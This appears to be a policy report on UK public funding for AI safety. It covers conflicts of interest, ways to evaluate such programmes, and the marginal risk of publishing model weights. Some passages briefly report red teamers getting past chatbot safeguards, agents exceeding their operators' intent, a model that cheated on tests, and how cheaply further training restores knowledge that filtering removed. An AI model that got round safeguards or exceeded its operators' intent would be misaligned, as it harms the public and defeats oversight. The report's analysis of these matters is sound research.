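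£200 million × ½ × 0.4 = £40 million

The credits' value to the lab depends on what it would have bought anyway. If it had planned to spend £30 million on these companies' models, the credits free £30 million for laboratories and salaries. Any credits beyond that are still useful, but probably worth less than their official price. The lab can spend credits only with the company that issued them, which discourages it from switching to a better model from another company.

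Access may be worth more than the credits. Developers restrict their strongest models for biology because the same knowledge can help an attacker, so even a lab with plenty of cash might not be allowed to use them. But the companies might not always be free to keep their promise. Another American order like that of June 2026 would make credits for the affected models useless while it lasted.

### The conflict of interest

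AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and also runs a fund to which both companies contribute, which raises the concern that it will go easier on them. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 8% of AISI's budget for 2025/26 and goes to outside researchers, not AISI's own staff, so withdrawing it would not close the institute. The prospect of losing the money might still make an official hesitate to publish a harsh finding while the company was deciding whether to give again.

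Company influence on the choice of research could be harder to notice. A company doesn't need to reject individual proposals if the fund already concentrates on problems it wants solved. The Alignment Project funds work on better ways to contain and align powerful AI, and developers can use the results. It is less likely to fund a study of whether governments should stop developers from building such systems. AISI may have chosen this agenda entirely on its merits, and alignment research would be worth funding even if companies contributed nothing. But outsiders cannot tell from the list of awards which projects researchers thought were not worth proposing.

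Researchers may also censor their criticism of OpenAI because they hope for a second grant, early access to a model or a job at the company. Of these, only the grant depends on the fund.

The case for accepting the money is still fairly strong. Without OpenAI's contribution, about 12 of the 60 projects might not have happened. Companies create much of the risk, so it seems fair that they pay for some of the research. If a government refused their money, taxpayers would have to fund all of it. Researchers who need closed models depend on the developers' cooperation even when all their funding is public.

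Pooling the money removes the most direct pressure on researchers. If a team funded by the Alignment Project finds a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, OpenAI cannot cancel the team's grant. Pooling protects the fund's managers less well, because they know who gave a fifth of the money. Capping each company's share would help, as would having companies pay several years' contributions in advance.

Independent selection protects the choice of projects if donors have no part in it. Companies can also pool money without a government. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, including Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The forum is an association of leading AI developers, so a public body such as AISI can more easily convince outsiders that the donors did not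 choose the recipients. Even at AISI the separation is incomplete, because the Alignment Project's advisory board includes a research scientist from Google DeepMind. Google is not among the listed funders, but it has an interest in which methods the field pursues. The scientist may well give excellent advice, but she should take no part in decisions about work on her employer's models.

Two further safeguards would cost almost nothing. The Alignment Project could publish how much each funder gave, in cash and in credits. Grant agreements could guarantee researchers the right to publish results critical of any donor, allowing a delay only when a company needs time to fix a dangerous flaw.

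The Biosecurity Lab needs stronger protection because it depends more on its suppliers. Most of its work creates little conflict of interest, since a lab that uses Claude to design a vaccine has no reason to hide anything about the vaccine. A conflict would arise if its biologists discovered that a supplier's model is also very good at helping someone design a pathogen. They would have a duty to warn the government while relying on that supplier for their remaining credits.

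AISI already studies how AI could help with biological weapons. It should continue that work, and the lab should be required to pass on any warning. The lab will be an independent non-profit. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities, but has not yet named its members or said whether they may work for the companies that supply the credits. Ministers could also keep enough of the £100 million in reserve for the lab to buy models elsewhere if a supplier withdrew.

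## Judging whether a programme worked

Ministers can show what they spent on AI safety much more easily than what the money achieved. AISI tests models and publishes reports, but this work makes the public safer only if developers or officials act on the findings. Even then, some might have done the same without AISI.

### From money to harm avoided

Programme evaluation usually separates four kinds of evidence. Inputs are the resources a programme uses, and outputs are what it produces directly. Outcomes are the changes that other people make as a result. Impact is the difference to people's lives, which for a safety programme mostly means harm avoided.

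| | In a safety programme | Example from AISI | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, staff, computing power | £66 million for 2025/26 | Anyone who reads the budget |
| Outputs | Papers, tests, software | Tests of more than 30 models | The developers of those models |
| Outcomes | Changes by developers or officials | A developer repairs a flaw before release | The developer, or a second test |
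| Impact | Harm avoided | An attack that fails or never happens | Often nobody |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. AISI might discover that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, but the developer might ignore the warning. Or the developer might fix the chatbot, but an attacker might use a different one.

Impact is the hardest to measure. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If British banks had suffered less than French ones that week, the reason might have been AISI's earlier advice, different software or luck.

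Official reporting on AISI mostly covers its outputs rather than their effects. In its last annual report, DSIT listed AISI under the aim of "technology you can trust" and called publishing a report on AI trends a key achievement. The only key indicator for that aim was the share of adults who had recently experienced potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which was 66% in mid-2025. AISI could do good or bad work without changing that figure. DSIT also tracked the share of businesses using AI (25% in January 2026, up from 10% two years earlier), but had no indicator for whether that AI was safe.

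### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. Additionality is the research or benefit that exists only because of the public money:

additional benefit = result with the programme − result without it

Suppose AISI reports 12 flaws in a new model and the developer repairs them all before release. If the developer's own staff would have found nine of them in time, AISI is responsible for three repairs. If they would have found those three a month after release, AISI's contribution is a month of protection from those flaws. AISI also adds less if a company cuts its own testing because the government does it for free.

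A programme's impact can even be negative. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about a series of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. AISI itself had reported at least one of them. An honest estimate of a programme's impact would subtract any harm from its own experiments.

Evaluators cannot directly observe what would have happened without a programme. For a grant scheme, they can compare applicants who got money with similar applicants who did not. Britain has only one AISI, so they have to rely more on evidence of who changed what and why.

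### What AISI reports and what others confirm

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. Models' success rates on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

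One of the most useful results came from an experiment in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with the help of leading AI models and others with only the internet. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. This is still an output of AISI, but a good one, because it estimates how much the models add to what people could already do.

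The 40-fold increase in effort looks more like an outcome, because it concerns a change in companies' products. But the developer may have strengthened the safeguards for its own reasons, and AISI does not claim credit. To estimate AISI's contribution, an evaluator would need to know which changes followed from its reports and whether the company had already planned them.

Outsiders can't repeat much of this work. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, for good reason. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies.

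The best outside evidence comes from the developers, who have little to gain from admitting that a government found flaws in their products. In their model documents, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding flaws in their models, Transformer reported. This shows that AISI found flaws the developers accepted as real, but not that the developers would have missed them. The documents credit no flaws to CAISI, but this is weaker evidence about the American centre, because developers choose what to list and CAISI may report some flaws privately.

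Journalists have also seen some of the work. A New York Times article republished by The Star describes how AISI staff got an unnamed chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The same team had got past the safeguards of the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and report back. Those repairs are the outcome that matters most, but the evidence for them here comes from an AISI employee. A count of the serious flaws companies had repaired, and of the repairs that survived a second test, would be much more convincing.

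Inspect, AISI's testing software, has been free for anyone to use since 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. DSIT calls it "an international reference point for AI evaluations" but gives no number of users. Downloads would be a poor measure, because one company's automated systems can download the same package thousands of times. A better measure would be the number of developers and foreign institutes that publish results obtained with Inspect. Many of them would otherwise have used another tool or written their own, so the additional benefit is probably time saved and results that are easier to compare.

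Even the number of models AISI tests depends partly on other people's decisions, so if it falls next year, the cause may be another decision in Washington. Outsiders may not know the number, because the government's October announcement of new tests did not name every model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### Whether AISI reduces surprise

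AISI's mission is to "minimise the surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to DSIT's government procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Forecasts offer a way to measure that surprise.

In the Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. Its tests published in May 2026 found a doubling every five months since late 2024, and Narayan told Parliament that most recent models were well ahead of even that trend. The two rates give very different results after a year:

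- doubling every eight months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as long
- doubling every five months: 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times as long

An official who planned on the slower rate would have expected about half the progress that the faster rate implies. AISI had warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, so this was not a failed prediction, but nobody can say how well AISI predicts either.

AISI could instead publish probabilities. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that some model will complete a specified simulated attack on a company network by next June. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, would be (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if a model does and 0.7² = 0.49 if none does. After a few dozen forecasts, an evaluator could compare AISI's average score with the score from simply extending last year's trend. If AISI did no better, its private access to models would not be improving its predictions,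 though that access might still be useful for finding flaws.

### Influence on policy

When the Trends Report came out, the UK government promised in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* to use the report to inform policy decisions. The advice that ministers gave companies after AISI tested Mythos is better evidence of influence than this promise, because the government acted on the results. But a minister told Parliament, according to Hansard, that many of the precautions needed against these new abilities were basic. The National Cyber Security Centre would probably have recommended those basic precautions anyway, so AISI's tests may have made the advice more urgent without changing it much.

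A letter from AISI late in 2026 may have had more effect. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico report, AISI warned that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control it. It saw no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough for much more powerful systems. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the letter and announced a new government committee on AI. The timing suggests the letter mattered, but ministers were also responding to a string of incidents and to MPs who wanted new laws, so the government might have set up the committee without it.

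Foreign governments have copied AISI too. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, told the New York Times that AISI had become a template for others. Copying shows that other governments think such an institute is worth having, but it is weaker evidence that AISI worked than a measured result would be.

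### Audits and inquiries

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, does not appear to have studied AISI's value for money. The recent work listed on the NAO's *Science and innovation* page includes an audit of DSIT's accounts for 2025–26, but that checks whether the figures are right, not whether the spending was worthwhile. The value-for-money reports listed there cover subjects such as DSIT's research infrastructure and UKRI's grants.

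According to The Independent, the NAO recommended in its report on grants that UKRI work with DSIT to define more clearly what outcomes they wanted from research spending. UKRI spends more than £9.5 billion a year, so the problem of vague aims extends well beyond AISI.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does similar work for Congress, does not appear to have assessed CAISI's results either. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 AI requirements that apply across the federal government, and its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is about how agencies buy AI.

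Parliament has come closer to judging whether AISI worked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced an inquiry whose first session heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, from four AI companies and from AISI. A month later, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs considered AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise but said it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. They want a separate regulator with power to delay or ban a release. The committee was judging AISI's legal position and did not estimate what AISI had achieved for its money.

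It isn't obvious which committee should do that. The Business and Trade Committee examines the business department, but AISI has belonged to the Cabinet Office since July 2026. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to AISI's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The summer's reorganisation may explain some of the delay, but a public body that nobody has audited should be easier for MPs to reach.

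### Why a country index says little about results

International comparisons have a similar weakness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI, using 130 yes-or-no questions grouped under 22 indicators. One question is whether the government has dedicated funding for AI safety research. Britain, with £60 million a year for AISI, would get the same "yes" as a country that spent £60,000.

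The answers place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. For the top tier in safety research, a country needs two inputs, a national research body or programme and dedicated funding, and two outputs, an official method of assessing risk and a published government report. A country with only a fund would remain in the bottom tier. A country could meet all four requirements even if no developer had ever changed a model because of its research.

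Some of the index's other questions are closer to outcomes, such as whether foreign institutions have used a country's safety tests to evaluate models and whether a regulator has suspended or restricted an AI system. The index does not combine its results into country scores or rankings, so a minister could not use it to support a claim to be "third in the world for AI safety".

Its most useful finding for programme evaluation is that only six of the 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Without them, a government cannot tell whether harm is falling, let alone whether the research it funds is the reason. *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of Britain's gaps.

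### Comparing winners with near misses

Grants are easier to evaluate than an institute because funded applicants can be compared with rejected ones. Reviewers try to choose the best teams, which would probably have done better anyway, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. A regression discontinuity study compares only applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. If a fund supports every proposal that scores 70 or more, for example, a team with 71 is probably much like a team with 69.

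Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this idea to study applications from 1980 to 2000 for standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. The agency mostly funded proposals in order of their reviewers' scores but sometimes made exceptions, so the economists used an applicant's position relative to the funding line to predict who would get money. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

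According to the economists, researchers who were denied grants often found other funding and carried on, so $1.7 million is not the cost of one paper. The grants could have paid for valuable research even if much of it would have happened without them. Alignment researchers have fewer possible funders than medical researchers do, so public grants may make more difference to them, but this needs checking.

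A partial lottery gives cleaner evidence. Reviewers fund the clearly excellent proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applications and made 60 awards. It could have funded the best 30, rejected the weakest 11 and drawn lots for the other 30 awards, leaving 30 funded and 30 unfunded applications separated only by chance.

When reviewers can barely distinguish two proposals, their choice is already partly luck. Choosing by lottery would at least let evaluators compare similar funded and unfunded proposals, though ministers may not like to tell a losing team that it was unlucky. The comparison would not show what funding did for the best proposals, because all of them would be funded.

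### Why 60 awards are too few

The Alignment Project's 800 applications sound like plenty of data, but the 60 awards limit what anyone can learn from them. Suppose that unfunded teams average 10 papers over five years, with a standard deviation of five, which means that roughly two-thirds of them write between five and 15. The smallest effect that a comparison would usually detect is:

2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/funded teams + 1/unfunded teams)

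The 2.8 comes from two conventions: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the grants do nothing, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size.

| Comparison | Smallest effect usually detected | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 lottery winners and 30 losers | 3.6 papers | Good |
| All 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted losers | 2.8 papers | Doubtful, since the winners looked better |
| All 60 winners and all 740 losers | 1.9 papers | Poor |
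| 800 winners and 800 losers of a lottery | 0.7 papers | Good |

If the grants had the same 7% effect as in the medical study, they would add 0.7 papers per team. To detect that reliably, the fund would need 800 winning teams and 800 rejected teams, but it made only 60 awards. Even with an unlimited number of rejected teams for comparison, the fund could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 1.8 papers per team. A regression discontinuity study would need still more teams, because it also has to estimate how results vary with reviewers' scores.

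Papers are also the wrong thing to count if the fund hopes for a few breakthroughs. If each of 60 projects has a 1% chance of producing one, the chance that none does is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A fund could therefore be well worth its money and still produce no breakthroughs.

Evaluators can pool results from several funds and rounds if these all record the same information. They can also ask simpler questions, such as whether rejected applicants did the research anyway. The Alignment Project could ask this of the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down, a year after the decision. If 30 had done the research with other money, then about a quarter of projects near the cutoff probably would not have happened without a grant, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better evidence than the assurances AISI's Challenge Fund asks for, which applicants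 who want the money will nearly always give.

### UKRI's staged funding

A funder can also learn from a programme before spending the whole budget. UKRI started its two new university laboratories with about £8 million each of the £60 million they may share. The rest, which is £22 million each if they split the total equally, depends on an autumn 2026 assessment that was meant to ensure "early progress and robust plans".

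UKRI announced the laboratories in June, so the assessors had only a few months of work to judge. They could check whether a laboratory had hired good people and written a sensible plan, but it was too early to know whether its ideas about AI would work. Each laboratory has £2 million set aside for at least ten doctoral students, who normally need three or four years to finish.

A review this early saves money only if it can recognise a failing laboratory. Suppose one laboratory in four is on course to fail and the review catches half of those. The expected saving is:

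¼ × ½ × £22 million = £2.75 million per laboratory

But the review will also make mistakes. If it cuts funding to one sound laboratory in ten, any given laboratory has a 7.5% chance of being sound and losing its funding. Researchers who know this will prefer projects that look promising within months. They may also hesitate to leave a permanent job for a laboratory that could lose most of its money by Christmas. A small first stage followed by a second review after two or three years would probably suit basic research better.

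### The danger of counting tests

If ministers judge a programme by how many tests it runs, they encourage it to choose easy ones. AISI's methods range from automatically marked question sets to experiments that measure how much a model helps people. A small team could run a question set on 50 models in the time it takes to recruit volunteers for one experiment. That would count as 50 tests and the experiment as one, even though the experiment may reveal much more about the danger.

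Counting flaws creates a different problem, because it is unclear whether a high number is good. If AISI finds 40 flaws in one year and 20 the next, the models may have become safer or the testers may have become worse at finding flaws.

An evaluator can separate the two by having a second team test the same model independently. Suppose AISI finds 20 flaws, CAISI finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. CAISI found half of AISI's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws there are:

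estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated five undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

### What to fix before the money is spent

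A programme that chooses its measures afterwards can always find one on which it did well. A government could settle these six before the first payment:

1. **Repairs.** Set a target for developers' responses, for example that they repair 80% of serious flaws within 60 days and that the repairs survive a second test. Publish the totals without describing the flaws.
2. **Detection.** Once a year, have an outside team hide known flaws in a model and publish the share that the institute's testers find.
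3. **Forecasts.** Publish at least 20 dated probabilities a year and compare their accuracy with a simple continuation of past trends.
4. **Decisions.** Ask officials to write down what they plan to do before they see a major test result, then record whether they changed their minds.
5. **Grants.** Keep every reviewer's score, draw lots among proposals too close to separate, and ask winners and near misses the same questions after one, three and five years.
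6. **Outside review.** Name an evaluator who can see secret results, set the date of the report, and state in advance what result would lead ministers to cut the budget.

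## What changes when model weights are published

Nobody can take back a model's weights after people have downloaded them, so a funder that stops paying for a project after a failed review cannot undo the release. A developer can keep some control by giving people access to the model without publishing the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places these choices on a spectrum from closed to open, where a release becomes irreversible once the public can download the weights.

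### Four levels of access

| | Developer's interface | Managed access | Open weights | Full open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users can do | Send requests, and sometimes pay for a customised version | Whatever their agreement allows, such as studying the model's inner workings | Run, study and change the model on their own computers | All of that, and rebuild the model with different data |
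| What the developer can monitor | All requests | Use on its own computers | Nothing on users' computers | Nothing on users' computers |
| What the developer can withdraw | The whole service | Access, and any copies that users agree to delete | Only its own hosted service | Only its own hosted service |

A developer that runs the interface can act on the misuse it sees. After Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News.

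Managed access suits people who need more access to a model than the public gets. A university team might study a model on the developer's computers for six months, while the developer logs what the team does. If the developer gives the team a copy instead, it has to trust the team to keep the file secure.

Open weights make users much less dependent on the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among the benefits private use and a stable version that the provider cannot change or discontinue. A hospital could use such a model on patients' records without sending the records abroad, and it would still have had its model in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. But the developer can no longer see misuse or ban anyone, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

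People who download a model's weights still need hardware to run it. The file for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one common program for running it calls for at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. People without such machines can pay a hosting company, which can monitor and ban them much as the developer of a closed model would, although a banned customer can go to another host.

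Few models are fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, has released a fully open national model, including its weights, data and training code. The data and code mostly help researchers, because an attacker who has the weights already has a working model.

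Since a developer can move from an interface to open weights but not back, it can gain a lot by waiting. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe to publish, with benefits of £10 million, and a 10% chance of causing £200 million of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of:

0.9 × £10 million − 0.1 × £200 million = −£11 million

If the developer first offers the model through an interface for six months, learns whether it is safe, and publishes the weights only if it is, the expected value becomes £8.1 million, even if the delay reduces the benefits by £1 million. If six months of use reveals only half of the dangerous cases, the expected value is −£1.9 million, and the developer should wait longer or keep the weights private.

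### Publishing papers, code and recipes

A team can publish a great deal about a model without publishing its weights. Test results show what the model can do, a paper explains an idea, and code may let others repeat an experiment. A training recipe reveals more, because it describes the data, settings and stages that produced the model. But if the model costs £50 million to train, someone with £1,000 cannot build it from the recipe, though they could rent a computer and run it for a while if they had the weights.

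Like model weights, a training recipe can't be withdrawn once it is published, and sometimes it matters more than the weights. If the recipe makes training ten times cheaper, competitors can use it to build models stronger than the original. For a small biology model that costs a few thousand pounds to train, the recipe may be almost as useful to an attacker as the weights.

Researchers already publish some parts of their work and withhold others. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, released models trained to lack certain knowledge of biology, along with the code for their filters, but withheld the documents that the filters had removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published their methods and results but withheld the weights, the removed data and the code for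 further training. They thought other people needed to know how weak the safeguard was, and a paper was enough to show this.

### Marginal risk

The danger of a release depends partly on what people can already get. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. As a calculation:

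marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Both amounts cover the period until someone else publishes an equally capable model. After that, attackers would have had the same abilities anyway.

A funder can start estimating that period for cyberattacks with AISI's measurements of July 2026. AISI matched leading open models with closed ones that performed about equally well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

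The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI considered this evidence weaker because it had fewer network exercises than short tasks. The range also applies only to the best open model of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another strong Chinese model, did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier.

Suppose a publicly funded team has a model that matches the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Attacks that use AI already cost the country £10 million a month, and publishing the weights would raise this to £14 million. If an equal open model would otherwise appear after four months, the marginal risk is:

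(£14 million − £10 million) × 4 = £16 million

With a gap of seven months, the marginal risk is £28 million. If the team's model only matches the closed models of three months ago, an equally capable open model is one to four months away, and the marginal risk falls to between £4 million and £16 million.

Mozilla's estimate of September 2026 provides a check. It uses tests by METR, a research non-profit, of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails more than half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The gap in time is therefore:

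5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap | Marginal risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months | £16–28 million |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | 4.4 months | £17.6 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months | £24–28 million |

The last row comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. In May, the group had found an average gap of only four months in general ability. Open models therefore seem to trail further in cyberattacks than in most other work, and a funder who used Mozilla's general figure would probably underestimate the cyber risk of a release.

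Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its estimate compares models running on hosted services. An attacker with a single server or one chip has to use a smaller open model, which is further behind closed models. Mozilla also calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but one strong closed release could widen it again.

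AISI had warned that open models might not match the large advance that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April, but GLM-5.3, released in August, came close on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own trials, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on part of a web browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On this test, run by a company that sells closed models, the open model trailed by about four months. Irregular's result was less dramatic, with GLM-5.3 completing three of its 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but similar progress in closed models had begun with one released in December 2025. In a separate test of finding flaws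 in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 drew on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so its score may exaggerate how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar code.

The calculation also assumes that the extra harm is the same every month. It may be greater in the first months, because defenders with access to the best closed models use the time between the closed and open releases to prepare. If both releases come on the same day, defenders lose that time.

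Looking at one release at a time can also hide a large increase. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions may compound. If each of 12 releases raises monthly harm by 5%, the total increase is:

1.05¹² − 1 ≈ 80%

Each developer could truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, but many could not demonstrate it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations do not systematically compare an open model with existing tools and closed models.

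### A weak chatbot and a specialised biology model

Suppose a government publishes the weights of a general chatbot that is worse at everything than models already available for download. An attacker has no reason to use it, so its marginal risk is close to zero, even if AI as a whole is doing a lot of harm.

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, so anyone looking for that knowledge already had alternatives. The release may therefore have added little risk, but the existing risk may already have been high, since the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

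A specialised model may have no such substitute. Protein models, for example, are trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Maiwald and colleagues note that specialised biology models are smaller than frontier systems and easier to train and share, yet their misuse could help someone design dangerous new pathogens. A general chatbot with the same number of weights might be poor even at writing business letters.

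Suppose a new biology model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by 1 in 100,000. The epidemic would kill ten million people, and no equal open model would appear for three years. The expected cost of publishing is:

10 million × 1/100,000 × 3 = 300 deaths

Publishing could still be right if the model helped scientists develop vaccines that saved more lives, and if managed access would have greatly slowed that work. The three-year figure is a guess, and a rival might appear much sooner because developers usually publish the weights of such models. AISI's figure of four to seven months does not apply here, because AISI measured only cyber abilities.

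### Making open models safer before release

Developers often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, but a little further training can bring it back. A newer approach is to remove the knowledge from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary text and others from text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, which left about 92% of documents unflagged. In one version, a small AI model then checked the flagged documents for the final phase of training and let harmless ones back in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

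The researchers tested the models with questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. They first cleaned up the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on the remaining questions, and about as well on other subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

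This is progress, but not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting the text may be harder, since O'Brien and colleagues' dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information given to it in a document, and no defence in the study withstood the strongest combined attack. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as abusive language. They also tried teaching the models false biology, which often raised the models' scores.

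*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, so that a model can still learn from the rest of the page. The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because its models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities. After token filtering, the largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about 1/30. An attacker would not have to make up that whole difference, because they could train the finished model further on medical text instead of training a new one.

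Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to get worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. They then measured how much further training each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage was twentyfold at this size but only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work better still in larger models. But two million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels. The result is not comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the teams used different models and different tests of recovery.

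Specialised biology models look harder to protect. Maiwald and colleagues, who included AISI staff, trained protein models with up to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the data. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, and most of the relevant data are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a genetics model whose developers had left out viruses that infect animals and plants. Even without further training, the numbers inside the model contained enough information to predict some properties of viruses. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering the training data is not enough for such models, and that developers may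 also have to control access to the models or the data.

Managed access would let vaccine researchers use a model with knowledge that the public version lacks, but training a separate model for every group of users is expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, into small removable modules. A developer could publish the model without its virology module and let approved laboratories use the complete version on the developer's computers. One training run replaced five, and the restricted versions performed much like separately filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They also resisted further training to restore the missing knowledge about as well, although the simulated attacker had only about 500,000 tokens to train on.

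### Actual misuse and benefits to defenders

These experiments measure what a model can predict or answer, not the harm it would cause. According to Maiwald and colleagues, no existing test for protein models connects a score to the risk of an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and how well safeguards for them will eventually work.

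The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its records and report it, but nobody keeps such records for copies of open models on private computers. A count of known cases could therefore show more misuse of closed models even if most criminals used open ones.

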